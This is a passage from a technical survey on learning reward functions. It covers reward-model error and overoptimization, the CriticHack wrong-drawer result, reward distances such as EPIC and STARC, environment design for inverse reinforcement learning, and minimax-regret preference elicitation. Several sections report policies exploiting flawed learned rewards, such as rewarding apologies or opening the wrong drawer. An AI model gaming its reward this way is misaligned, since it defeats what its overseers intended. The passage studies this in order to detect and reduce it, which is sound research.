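A tester can estimate e(π̂) by running π̂ and having people label its behaviour, but she cannot estimate e(π) this way because nobody knows the best policy. If the delivery robot wrongly avoids a safe bridge, labels on the routes it takes do not reveal the minutes it wastes. She can, however, replace π with a known policy, such as the one in use before training. She can then sample behaviour from both policies and use fresh labels to bound how much worse the new policy could be than the old one.

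Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons on new behaviour throughout training. This helps the policy that produces the behaviour, but it does not make the reward function safe for other policies. For example, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a learned reward function did worse when the original agent had trained for longer. They trained fifty new agents for each length of original training and kept the number of comparisons the same, so a shortage of labels does not explain the result. In their two-room gridworld, some agents retrained on a single reward model did much better than the original agent, and almost as many ended with close to zero reward.

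Another approach updates the reward model as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes feeding the language model's internal states to the reward model during training, so that the policy is no longer trained against a fixed reward model. However, internal states are not human judgements, so they cannot by themselves show that an apology was unhelpful.

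### Whether real training reaches the worst case

Fluri and colleagues treat the learner as a black box, so they consider every R̂ within the error limit, including those whose error all falls where it does the most damage. Deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how many of the failures seen in practice come from the mechanism in their proofs.

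*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* provides a mathematical argument for the optimistic view. It analyses policy gradient, the usual training method for language models, which raises the probability of responses that score above the current average. A response influences each update in proportion to its current probability, so a wrong reward for a very unlikely response has little effect at first. Suppose R̂ and R differ by at most Δ, and only on a set of responses with initial probability p. Policies trained on the two functions stay within a distance τ of each other up to time T if

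p ≤ 2τ / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector that describes a response. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses.

With τ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the initial probability must be below about 5 in 10 million for T = 1 and below 2 in 100 billion for T = 2, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. It also assumes a simple class of policies and a single prompt. This result is compatible with that of Fluri and colleagues, who assume that the policy fully optimises the learned reward, because rare errors may do no harm in a short training run and still determine what a perfect optimiser would do.

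### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how, during training against a fixed reward model, the learned reward almost always keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. An engineer cannot tell from a good held-out score when the true reward will start to fall, or how good the policy will be before then.

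*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) identifies one reason. A reward model may rank responses correctly but give nearly equal scores to those a particular language model tends to produce, and that language model then learns slowly.

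How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on how far the optimiser can move from the original distribution of answers. *RewardBench 2* tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four on most of its 1,865 prompts. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when a system generated 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. This procedure can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the average error over the chosen answers is at most 16 times the average error over the original ones, whereas reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit.

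The same study used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on one language model. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores predicted weaker results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, at about the level of a comparable model that scored 60.3 on the nine tasks. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different model lineages, even when the reward model was among the best on the benchmark.

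*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports experiments with four small language models and 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4. Ignoring ranking mistakes on responses that scored below the language model's current average usually improved the prediction, because training moves away from those responses anyway, but the correlation was still below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on rare responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these experiments.

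### A common failure behind a good score

A good average can also hide a frequent failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored each run from eight camera images. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs, and in another 14.1% it pulled open the upper drawer instead.

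If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, little better than a coin toss. These made up only 17% of the failures, and Robometer recognised the rest about 91% of the time, so the overall figure was

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. They then ran the policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, 10.0% after training on task completion, and 8.3% before either. An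 engineer who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

The KL penalty explains the result. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average learned reward exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. The average was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.32 for all runs, so both became more frequent, replacing runs in which the robot achieved little.

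Luo and colleagues turned this into a test in which an engineer runs the initial policy before training, labels each run by its type of outcome, and compares the average learned reward for each type. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In a task with two cubes, they predicted that training would increase stacking of the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

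The test needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, while a single training run produces 5,040. But the engineer must know which type of failure to look for, and the initial policy must already produce it often enough to estimate that failure's average reward. The test therefore does not protect against the rare behaviour in the proofs of Fluri and colleagues.

### Distances between reward functions

In a benchmark, where the true reward function is known, a tester can compare it directly with the learned one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any decision. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any function Φ of the state, also leaves every decision unchanged. The terms in v in the result of Cao and colleagues have this form.

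Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both changes. It first replaces each reward function by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions. Any potential shaping cancels out. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

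A small EPIC distance bounds the regret between optimal policies:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K is a factor large enough that neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the chosen distribution does. The bound holds even for new transition probabilities, but K is large when the distribution rarely includes a transition that an optimal policy makes often. With 100 street corners, four actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as high as 40,000. At that K and γ = 0.9, the distance would have to be below about 0.00000016 to guarantee a regret under ‖R‖₂.

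In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that ‖R‖₂ can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same, so the EPIC bound does little to limit the share of the attainable reward that a policy loses. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), uses the transition probabilities of a particular environment. A typical version subtracts the part of each reward function that depends only on shaping, averages over the possible next states, rescales the result and measures the remaining difference. They prove that the regret, as a share of range(J), is at most a constant times this distance. They also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies gives a large regret.

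DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), an earlier measure, also uses transition probabilities, but its designers did not prove a regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states.

| Distance | Uses transition probabilities | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
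| EPIC | no | yes, scaled by ‖R‖₂ | no | 0.778 |
| DARD | yes | none proved | not in general | 0.782 |
| STARC | yes | yes, as a share of range(J) | yes | 0.856 |

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart on a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. A distance near 0.5 therefore means that two functions are roughly unrelated, not that they half agree.

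Estimating these distances is harder in large environments. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance from samples and got 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is zero. They got 1.71 for a function and its negative. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

A STARC distance also applies only to the environment in which the tester computes it. In a town without ice, the distance between the delivery robot's reward functions with k = 0 and k = −10 is zero. To detect the difference, the tester has to use the transitions of a town with ice.

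### Why one test problem is not enough

Robotics researchers often test reward learning on simulated users whose true weights they know. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines the two usual kinds of measure. One compares the learned weights with the true ones, for example by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The other is the true reward of the path that is best under the learned weights.

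In one of their examples, a user gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one, (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. On one planning problem, (0.4, 0.6) has a regret of 0.08 and (0.6, 0.4) has a regret of 0.52. When the goal moves, the regrets are 0.17 and 0, respectively. The estimate with the lower regret therefore depends on the planning problem, even though both estimates have the same alignment.

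Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that an estimate can score well on either kind of measure and still have a large regret. The lost reward has no upper limit even when the alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, because a small error in a weight can multiply a very large feature. Any imperfect estimate, however well it does on a training problem, may also earn almost none of the achievable reward on some test problems.

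They also ran simulations with random weights in place of learned ones, on 1,000 combinations of a user and a planning problem for each of three robot tasks. The average correlation between alignment and true reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. The average correlation between reward on a training problem and reward on a test problem varied by task, from 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving to 0.80 for serving drinks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest selecting test problems actively or adversarially. Unlike random selection, this could bound the error on any test problem, but they did not develop a method.

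## Choosing tasks that reveal the reward function

Amin and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent that designs its own tasks can learn a person's reward function to any desired accuracy from a few demonstrations. Its regret is then small on every later task with the same states. The result holds if the agent can build any environment, the person acts optimally, and the person's underlying preferences stay the same across tasks.

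### What no task can reveal

Let θ be the person's lasting reward function and R the reward for a particular task. The agent knows R, and the person maximises θ + R. Amin and colleagues aim to identify θ only up to behavioural equivalence, which they prove means up to an additive constant.

One half of the proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. These shares sum to one, so adding 5 to the reward of every state adds 5 to the average reward of every policy and does not change any decision.

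For the other half, suppose θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and let the task reward be −θ′. A person with reward function θ′ gets zero everywhere and has no preference between policies. A person with reward function θ still finds some state j better than some state i. If the environment offers a choice at i between staying and moving permanently to j, staying is optimal for θ′ but not for θ. So for any two reward functions that are not equivalent, some task separates them.

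In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied the case without task rewards, where the scale of the rewards makes no difference. They call this harmless ambiguity representational. They call ambiguity experimental when it remains only because the person has not yet acted in the right environment, and better tasks can remove it. Scale matters once someone adds a known task reward, such as a five-point bonus for a fast delivery, because the agent must then weigh the bonus against the person's other preferences.

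### A binary search on every state at once

Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0 and assume that all other rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their agent uses the same environment for every task and changes only the task rewards. Each state other than the reference state has two actions, one that stays there and one that moves to the reference state, which has no exit.

If the person stays in state s, then θ(s) + R(s) ≥ 0. If the person leaves, then θ(s) + R(s) ≤ 0. The agent sets R(s) to minus the midpoint of the interval that could still contain θ(s), so each choice halves the interval. For a state with a true reward of −0.3, the search goes as follows:

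| Task | Task reward R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | Person's choice | Remaining interval for θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.300 | leave | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.200 | stay | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.050 | leave | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.075 | stay | −0.375 to −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.013 | stay | −0.3125 to −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.2813 | −0.019 | leave | −0.3125 to −0.2813 |
| 7 | 0.2969 | −0.003 | leave | −0.3125 to −0.2969 |

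After seven tasks, the midpoint of the interval is within 1/128, or about 0.008, of the true reward. The agent can set a different task reward in every state, so it runs the searches for all states at the same time. Seven tasks are therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

This bounds the largest error, which in turn bounds the regret on every later task. With γ = 0.9, the regret is at most 2 × 0.0078/0.1, or about 0.16 points, for any transition probabilities and any known task reward. A random held-out test gives no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only the states on the agent's list, so the agent never queries ice if nobody has included it as a state.

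Seven tasks also require a lot of human work. Each demonstration has to show what the person would do from every state, so with 100 states besides the reference state, the person makes 700 choices across the seven tasks. If each demonstration were a single run from one starting state, it would settle only one comparison, because the person either stays there or moves permanently to the reference state. The agent would then need seven runs per state.

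### Using the environment instead of task rewards

Amin and Singh get a similar result by changing only the transition probabilities. Their agent first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. In each round, the agent pairs up the remaining states and lets the person either stay in one or move to its partner, which halves the number of contenders. In every other state, the agent then lets the person choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the person is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent finds it by binary search.

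With 100 states, finding the best and worst states takes seven environments each, and the gambles take six more to reach an accuracy of 0.01. The total is about 20, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In a real town, however, nobody can set up a street corner that leads to the best place with probability 0.7 and the worst with probability 0.3.

Amin and Singh therefore also consider an agent that must choose from a fixed collection of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the most volume from the candidate set, whatever the person does there. If some strategy can guarantee removing a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule needs at most 4.6n environments to guarantee removing that much, less at most 1% of the initial volume. The largest error can still be large when the volume is small, because a candidate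 set can be very thin in most directions and long in one.

In simulations, the agent could add walls to a 10 × 10 grid to make different mazes. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with an approximate version of the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The greedy version needed only 16 mazes to match the random rule's result after 25. With any single maze, the error stayed above 5, because a person who walks straight to the best square reveals little about the others.

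### When an adversary chooses the tasks

A deployed agent usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose both the environment and the task reward. The agent proposes a policy, and the person objects only if the policy's loss exceeds ε. Amin and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ, so this loss is an average per step. When γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a regret of 0.1 points.

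The agent keeps an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, that contains every θ still possible. Let d be the number of unknown rewards. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every θ with entries between −1 and 1.
2. When a task arrives, take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the estimate of θ, and propose the policy that is best for c + R.
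3. If the person accepts the policy, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.
4. If the person objects and shows an optimal policy, compare the time shares x\* of that policy with the time shares x of the agent's. Discard every θ for which (θ − c) · (x\* − x) is negative, and put the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest.

The discarded part never contains the true θ. Under θ + R, the person's policy beats the agent's by more than ε. Under c + R, it doesn't beat the agent's policy at all, since the agent chose the best policy for c + R. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives

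(θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε.

With one unknown, the ellipsoid is an interval, and each mistake halves it. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a range of −12 to 8 for k, its reward per minute on ice. It uses the midpoint, −2, and takes the frozen bridge. A person whose k is −10 corrects it by taking the road, so the robot discards every value above −2. The person's choice shows that k is at most −3, but the proof needs only the cut through the centre.

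With more unknowns, the new ellipsoid has to bulge around the remaining half, so its volume falls by less. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which for d = 10 is a reduction of at least 4.4%. The volume also has a lower limit. Any θ that the agent discards differs from the true one by more than ε/2 in some entry, so a small region around the true θ always survives. The initial ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and the surviving region contains a ball of radius ε/4. Dividing the total possible fall in log volume by the minimum fall per mistake gives

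number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570 mistakes when d = 10 and about 168,000 when d = 100, whereas the binary search needs only seven tasks in either case. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes of travel and minutes on ice, d is the number of features, and the number of states does not matter.

The number of mistakes must depend on d to some extent. In the lower-bound proof, the adversary asks about one unknown at a time and sets the task reward so that the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Any agent then errs about half the time, and each answer only halves one interval. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least of order d log(1/ε). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof gives at least 12 mistakes, far below the upper bound of 1,570.

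### Late mistakes and costly mistakes

The mistake bound limits how many mistakes the robot can make, but not when it makes them. An adversary can send the robot to dry towns a million times and then to a frozen bridge. The million successes leave the ellipsoid unchanged, so they do not reduce the number of mistakes still possible. Amin and colleagues prove that if no task could cause another mistake, every entry of the estimate is within ε of the true one. But an agent cannot conclude that its estimate is this accurate just because it has not made a mistake for a long time.

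The bound also counts every loss above ε as one mistake. On the first task, the agent's estimate is zero everywhere, so without a task reward, all policies look equally good to it. It may settle in a state worth −1 when the person would have chosen one worth 1. That loss of 2 per step counts the same as a loss of 0.011. A limit of 1,570 mistakes therefore offers little protection if a single bad outcome is unacceptable.

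Later research bounds the total loss over all tasks instead. In Sakaue's (2026) *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, an adversary presents a set of options in each round, and the agent chooses one and then sees an option that is best for the person. Sakaue proves that the expected total loss is at most a constant times √d, however many rounds there are, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. The expected number of losses above ε is therefore at most the expected total divided by ε, but smaller losses may continue forever.

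The constant in the proof is 2²¹, about two million, and Sakaue did not try to reduce it. For d = 10, the bound on total loss is 6.6 million. A single loss is at most 2 in this setting, so the bound is no better than the trivial one until the agent has handled more than three million tasks. The algorithm also has no known efficient version. Sakaue cites a more practical method from 2026 that solves one optimisation problem per round and has a total loss of order d. Both methods require the person to show the best option in every round, whereas the ellipsoid algorithm requires a demonstration only after a mistake.

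### A fixed environment and single runs

Amin and colleagues analyse the case in which the agent chooses the task rewards but the environment stays fixed. For example, a company may be able to change what it pays for each delivery but not rebuild the town. If every policy spends the same share of time in each state, the agent can't learn anything about θ from the person's behaviour. More generally, the agent can learn θ fully only if the available policies differ in every direction in which θ could vary.

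They measure this with a number called the spread. They put the time shares of K policies side by side in a matrix, subtract the average policy, and take the d-th largest singular value, which shows how much the policies vary in the direction where they vary least. With suitable task rewards, the largest error after a number of tasks of order d² log(d/ε) is at most

ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

When there are two routes and the only unknown is the reward for time on ice, this bound simplifies to ε divided by the difference between the routes' shares of time on ice. If one route spends half its time on ice and the other none, the error is at most 2ε. If the shares differ by only 0.01, the bound rises to 100ε, and if neither route touches ice, the error has no bound.

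The proof sets the task reward to −c, so that all policies look equally good to the agent, and then has the agent pick the worst one. The agent can be sure of picking the worst policy only if it knows θ. The theorem therefore shows that a revealing sequence of tasks exists, but does not give the agent a complete procedure for finding one.

People also rarely demonstrate a full policy, so in another version the agent and the person each produce single runs. The person watches the agent and objects when an action is worse than the best available one by more than ε. The person then demonstrates from that state, because a demonstration from the original starting point might never reach it. A single run depends partly on chance, so the agent averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut.

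With high probability, the number of mistakes is then of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this by at least 100. With complete demonstrations and d = 10, the same change raises the original bound by only about 50%.

### Choosing among environments that exist

Experimenters can often move obstacles or change the friction of a surface, even if they cannot build arbitrary gambles. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a probability distribution over reward functions. For each available environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under this distribution. They ask for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest, then update the distribution and repeat.

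Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to k = 0 and k = −10. At the frozen bridge, the expected regret is 7 points for crossing and 3 for taking the road, which is the best policy. In a dry town, the best policy has zero expected regret, so the method selects the bridge for a demonstration. If the highest expected regret falls to zero, the average reward function gives an optimal policy in every available environment. This protects the person only if the distribution has not ruled out the true reward function.

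In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, this method located every goal after three chosen mazes. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and neither did repeated demonstrations in one maze. The advantage was less consistent in continuous control tasks, which the researchers scored from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for expert behaviour. In new test environments, choosing environments scored 71 against 53 for random choice in a maze, and 69 against 53 for a simulated swimmer. Random choice scored slightly higher for two other simulated robots, 56 against 52 and 40 against 35, but these differences are within the margin of error. Copying the expert scored 130 for the swimmer, so that task did not require inferring a reward function.

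Villin and colleagues added a guarantee in 2026. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert maximises reward plus a randomness bonus of known size. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. The agent warms up by trying all the environments in turn, then asks for demonstrations where this response is largest relative to the information it already has.

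After the warm-up, the worst-case regret over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. In any other environment, the bound has an extra term for combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveal. For example, if all the available environments are dry, further demonstrations do not reduce the uncertainty about ice, and the bound depends on how large the weights are allowed to be.

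In experiments with 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes achieved the same worst-case regret with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Villin and colleagues also learned reward functions from 100 demonstrations in sets of ten small random environments and tested them in 1,000 new environments. In an evenly diverse set, reward functions transfer about equally poorly between all pairs of environments, while in an unevenly diverse set some pairs transfer much better than others. The table shows the worst-case regret over the new environments.

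| How the agent chose environments | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Active choice helped most where some environments were much more informative than others. The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee does not cover it. The warm-up length that the proof requires depends on the unknown reward function, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations.

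The two groups disagree about mazes in which walls block every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues call these mazes uninformative and count them as a drawback of random selection, but the active rule of Villin and colleagues often picked them. Villin and colleagues' expert wanders at random when it can't reach a goal, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. This inference depends on the expert behaving that way. A person who gave up or tried to climb over the walls would not provide the same information.

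Testers do not always need to identify the reward function fully. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even if they do not fully identify the reward. A tester who already knows the reward function may need only two specially built environments to verify it.

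If no further demonstrations are possible, the agent still has to act on some member of the candidate set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging the policies that the candidates produce. They show that planning with the centroid of a bounded part of the candidate set yields this average policy, and give a formula for the centroid. If the robot's k may be anywhere from −10 to 0, the centroid is −5 and the robot takes the road at the frozen bridge. This is a reasonable compromise, but the robot still incurs a regret of 6 points if the true k is 0.

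### Imperfect people and changing preferences

One wrong choice by the person early in the binary search can remove the true reward from the interval, and no later answer will bring it back. Some later methods can cope with imperfect demonstrations if the total or typical size of the errors is limited.

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, let the person choose suboptimally in a sequence of T tasks. If Δ is the person's total shortfall, the agent's total loss relative to the person's own choices is at most of order

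d ln T + √(Δ d ln T).

With d = 10, T = 10,000 and Δ = 100, the first term is about 92 and the second about 96, ignoring constant factors. Comparing the agent with the best possible choices requires adding the person's own shortfall of 100. The agent does not need to know Δ in advance.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several people in one environment. Each person has a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal, and a reward function stays in the candidate set only if it is consistent with every limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and the paper gives a condition under which the set must shrink. Suppose rewards are scaled to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, as in the paper. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and a new one spends 20% of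 the time on other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new person's declared limit is below 0.2/100, or 0.002.

They also prove that if some weighted mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their declared limits are small, the policy that is optimal under the true reward function is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. Another result requires no near-optimal demonstrator, only enough variety among demonstrators whose declared limits are close to their actual shortfalls. The results depend on accurate limits, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function and one that is too high leaves in many wrong ones.

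None of these methods allows the person's lasting preferences to change between tasks. In the setting of Amin and colleagues, goals can vary only through R, which the agent knows. If townspeople accept more risk on ice for medicine than for pizza, a binary search that mixes the two kinds of delivery would combine answers about two different values of k and could end at a number that is wrong for both. Treating ice with medicine and ice with pizza as separate features solves this problem but increases d, and it works only if the tester has thought of the difference.

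## Choosing questions that lower the worst possible regret

Identifying a reward function usually takes more answers than making a good decision. At the frozen bridge, the delivery robot only has to know whether k, its reward per minute on ice, is above or below −3. Some methods therefore stop the questions once the agent has a policy whose regret is low under every reward function that still fits the answers, even though most of the reward function is still unknown.

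### Maximum regret and minimax regret

Let C be the candidate set. The maximum regret of a policy π is its regret under the candidate that is worst for it:

MR(π, C) = max over R in C of [max over π′ of J(π′, R) − J(π, R)].

The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret over the candidate reward functions in C. If C contains the true reward function, the policy's true regret cannot exceed this maximum. Answers only remove candidates from C, so the bound cannot rise.

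Suppose an agent must pick one of three options, which are worth w, 1 − w and 0.5, and knows only that the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The first option has a maximum regret of 1, because if w is 0, it is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The second has the same maximum regret, because w may be 1. The third is worth 0.5 whatever w is, and no option is ever worth more than 1, so its maximum regret is 0.5. Until the agent knows more about w, it should take the third option.

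The agent may now ask whether w is at least some value. The table shows the smallest maximum regret it can achieve after each answer.

| Question | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is w at least 0.5? | 0 | 0 |
| Is w at least 0.6? | 0 | 0.2 |
| Is w at least 0.9? | 0 | 0.5 |

The first question settles the matter. After a "yes", w could still be anything from 0.5 to 1, but the first option is best throughout that range. After a "no" to the last question, w may be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The second option could then lose 0.8 and the third 0.5, so the agent stays with the third and the bound does not move. (An agent that can choose between options at random could lower it to 0.44.)

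Minimax regret is different from maximising the worst-case value. If every route loses 1,000 points under one candidate, that candidate determines the worst-case value of every policy, but it has no effect on regret because no route would do better than another.

### Asking until the bound is low enough

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned this criterion into a procedure for questioning a person. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each unknown reward and then repeats three steps:

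1. Compute the minimax-regret policy and its maximum regret.
2. If the maximum regret is below a chosen threshold, stop and use the policy.
3. Otherwise, ask whether one particular reward is at least some value, narrow its limits accordingly, and return to step 1.

The first step has infinitely many candidates to check, so the program collects bad cases one at a time. In the example with three options, suppose it starts with the first option. A search for the worst case finds w = 0, with a regret of 1. The program switches to the second option, which is best for w = 0, but a new search finds w = 1, where that option also has a regret of 1. The third option has the lowest worst-case regret over these two cases, at 0.5. The next search finds nothing worse than 0.5, so the answer is exact, even though the program has collected only two values of w.

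In a Markov decision process, each search for a worst case is a hard optimisation problem. Regan and Boutilier later sped up this search in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* by using a list of nondominated policies, those that are best for at least one possible reward function. The full list is usually too long to help, so they keep part of it and add or remove policies as the answers arrive.

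The last search also produces an opposing policy, the one that would have been best in the worst case. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" rule uses it to choose the next question. For each state and action, the rule combines how uncertain the reward is with how often the current policy or the opposing one would collect it, then selects the reward with the largest result. At the frozen bridge, one policy takes the bridge and the other takes the road. Neither passes through a crowded square, so the rule would select a question about ice, not about c, the reward per minute in crowded squares.

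In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier obtained near-optimal policies with such questions, without needing a precise value for every part of the reward function.

The bound covers every reward function within the limits, so it needs no assumption about which ones are likely. It does need correct answers, known transition probabilities, and initial limits that contain the true rewards. It also applies to only one environment. If the robot moves to a town where the choice of route changes at k = −5, the program has to compute the bound again and may have to ask more questions.

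### Informative questions about the wrong thing

The most common alternative is to ask the question with the highest information gain. Information gain is the entropy of the answer (how unpredictable it is, in bits) minus the part due to noise in the person's answers. A yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely and the person answers without noise.

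If all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the first question under this rule is also whether w is at least 0.5. The two approaches differ when some unknowns have no effect on the decision. Suppose c lies between −7 and −3, and the robot assigns equal probability to all values in that range. It assigns a probability of 90% to k = 0 and 10% to k = −10. Its next delivery can go over the frozen bridge or by road.

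| Question | Information gain | Smallest maximum regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 points |
| Is c at least −5? | 1 bit | 6 points |
| Should the robot take the bridge or the road? | 0.47 bits | 0 points |

Before the robot asks any questions, its safest choice is the road, which loses 6 points if k is 0. The most informative question is about crowded squares, but the answer leaves this bound unchanged. The robot can then ask another question that halves the remaining range of c, which again gives one bit. If the answers are noiseless, a robot that maximises information gain will keep asking about crowded squares and never ask about ice. Real answers become less reliable as the compared routes become more similar, so the information gain from these questions eventually falls and the robot asks about ice, after some wasted questions.

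In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) criticise information gain for giving every parameter equal importance, including those that affect only a few trajectories. It also doesn't account for where the robot will work, which matters if people answer questions about a simulator but the robot operates in the real world.

Their method lets the designer choose a measure of how well two reward functions agree, such as the EPIC distance or how similarly they rank a set of real-world trajectories. It then picks the question after which two randomly drawn candidates should agree most. If the measure is regret at the frozen bridge, the question about c has no value and the question about the route has the most. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning reward functions that transfer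 to new domains. But their criterion averages over the candidates, so it does not limit the regret under the worst one.

### Showing people the two paths with the most at stake

Most people can compare two paths, even if they cannot say whether the reward for a state is at least 0.4. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use regret to choose which paths to compare. They define regret as the ratio of a path's cost to the cost of the best path, both under the true weights. If a path costs 12 and the best path costs 10, the first path's regret is 1.2.

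The program scores pairs of candidate weight vectors. For each pair, it finds the best path under each candidate, adds up the regret of each path under the other candidate's weights, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates. It then shows the person the two paths from the highest-scoring pair. Either answer is evidence against a candidate under which the robot could have made a high-regret mistake.

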